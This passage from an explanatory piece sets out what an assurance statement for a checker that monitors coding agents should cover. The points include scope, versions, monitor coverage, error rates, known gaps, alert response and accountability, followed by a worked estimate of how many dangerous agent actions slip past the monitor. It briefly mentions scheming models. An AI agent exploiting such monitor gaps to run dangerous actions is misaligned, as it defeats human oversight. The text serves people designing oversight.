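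The September guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Someone who runs a coding agent can still adapt much of them.

A safety case can itself give false assurance. According to a passage quoted in *should the ai safety community prioritize safety cases*, good safety cases are very difficult to write or to review effectively, and there is little empirical evidence that they work. Practitioners still mostly consider them effective. Their clearest benefit is that they put hidden assumptions in writing, so others can challenge them.

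For a checker, an assurance statement should cover at least these points:

1. What it applies to. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions under which they expect it to be safe. Here the boundary should include the agent, the checker, the fixed rules and the sandbox. The statement should name the harms it covers and should say plainly if it doesn't cover a scheming model.
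2. Versions and dates. The statement should list the exact models, instructions and settings that the developer tested, and the changes that would require a new test.
3. Coverage, with the total it refers to. In March OpenAI's monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but that figure didn't include every other use of its models. In August, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported, the company expanded monitoring beyond high-risk internal deployments and frontier training runs.
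4. Error rates for each kind of danger. Readers need the number of cases, the confidence intervals, the false-alarm rate and the names of those who wrote and labelled the tests.
5. Objections and known gaps. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents and an account of the remaining risk. Apollo plans to publish the questions it couldn't assess, which is good practice for any tester. thezvi worries that listing risks encourages people to overlook those that nobody thought of, so a complete-looking list shouldn't count as evidence of safety.
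6. The response to an alert. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and for records of the agent's actions that nobody can alter afterwards.
7. Who is responsible. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior people to review each training run, each with the power to veto it. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. A smaller team could name one person who has the authority to turn the agent off.

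The statement should also estimate how many dangerous actions will still run. Suppose that a company's agents take 100,000 actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. If 90% of those reach the checker and it catches 83% of them, the end-to-end miss rate is

1 − (0.90 × 0.83) ≈ 25%.

About 25 dangerous actions would therefore run each month. If the 83% came from only 52 test cases, as in Anthropic's March test, uncertainty in the catch rate alone would make the range about 18 to 37. If the sandbox and backups make nine in ten of the 25 harmless or reversible, two or three a month would still do lasting damage. The person who signs the statement has to decide whether that is acceptable for the systems the agent can reach.
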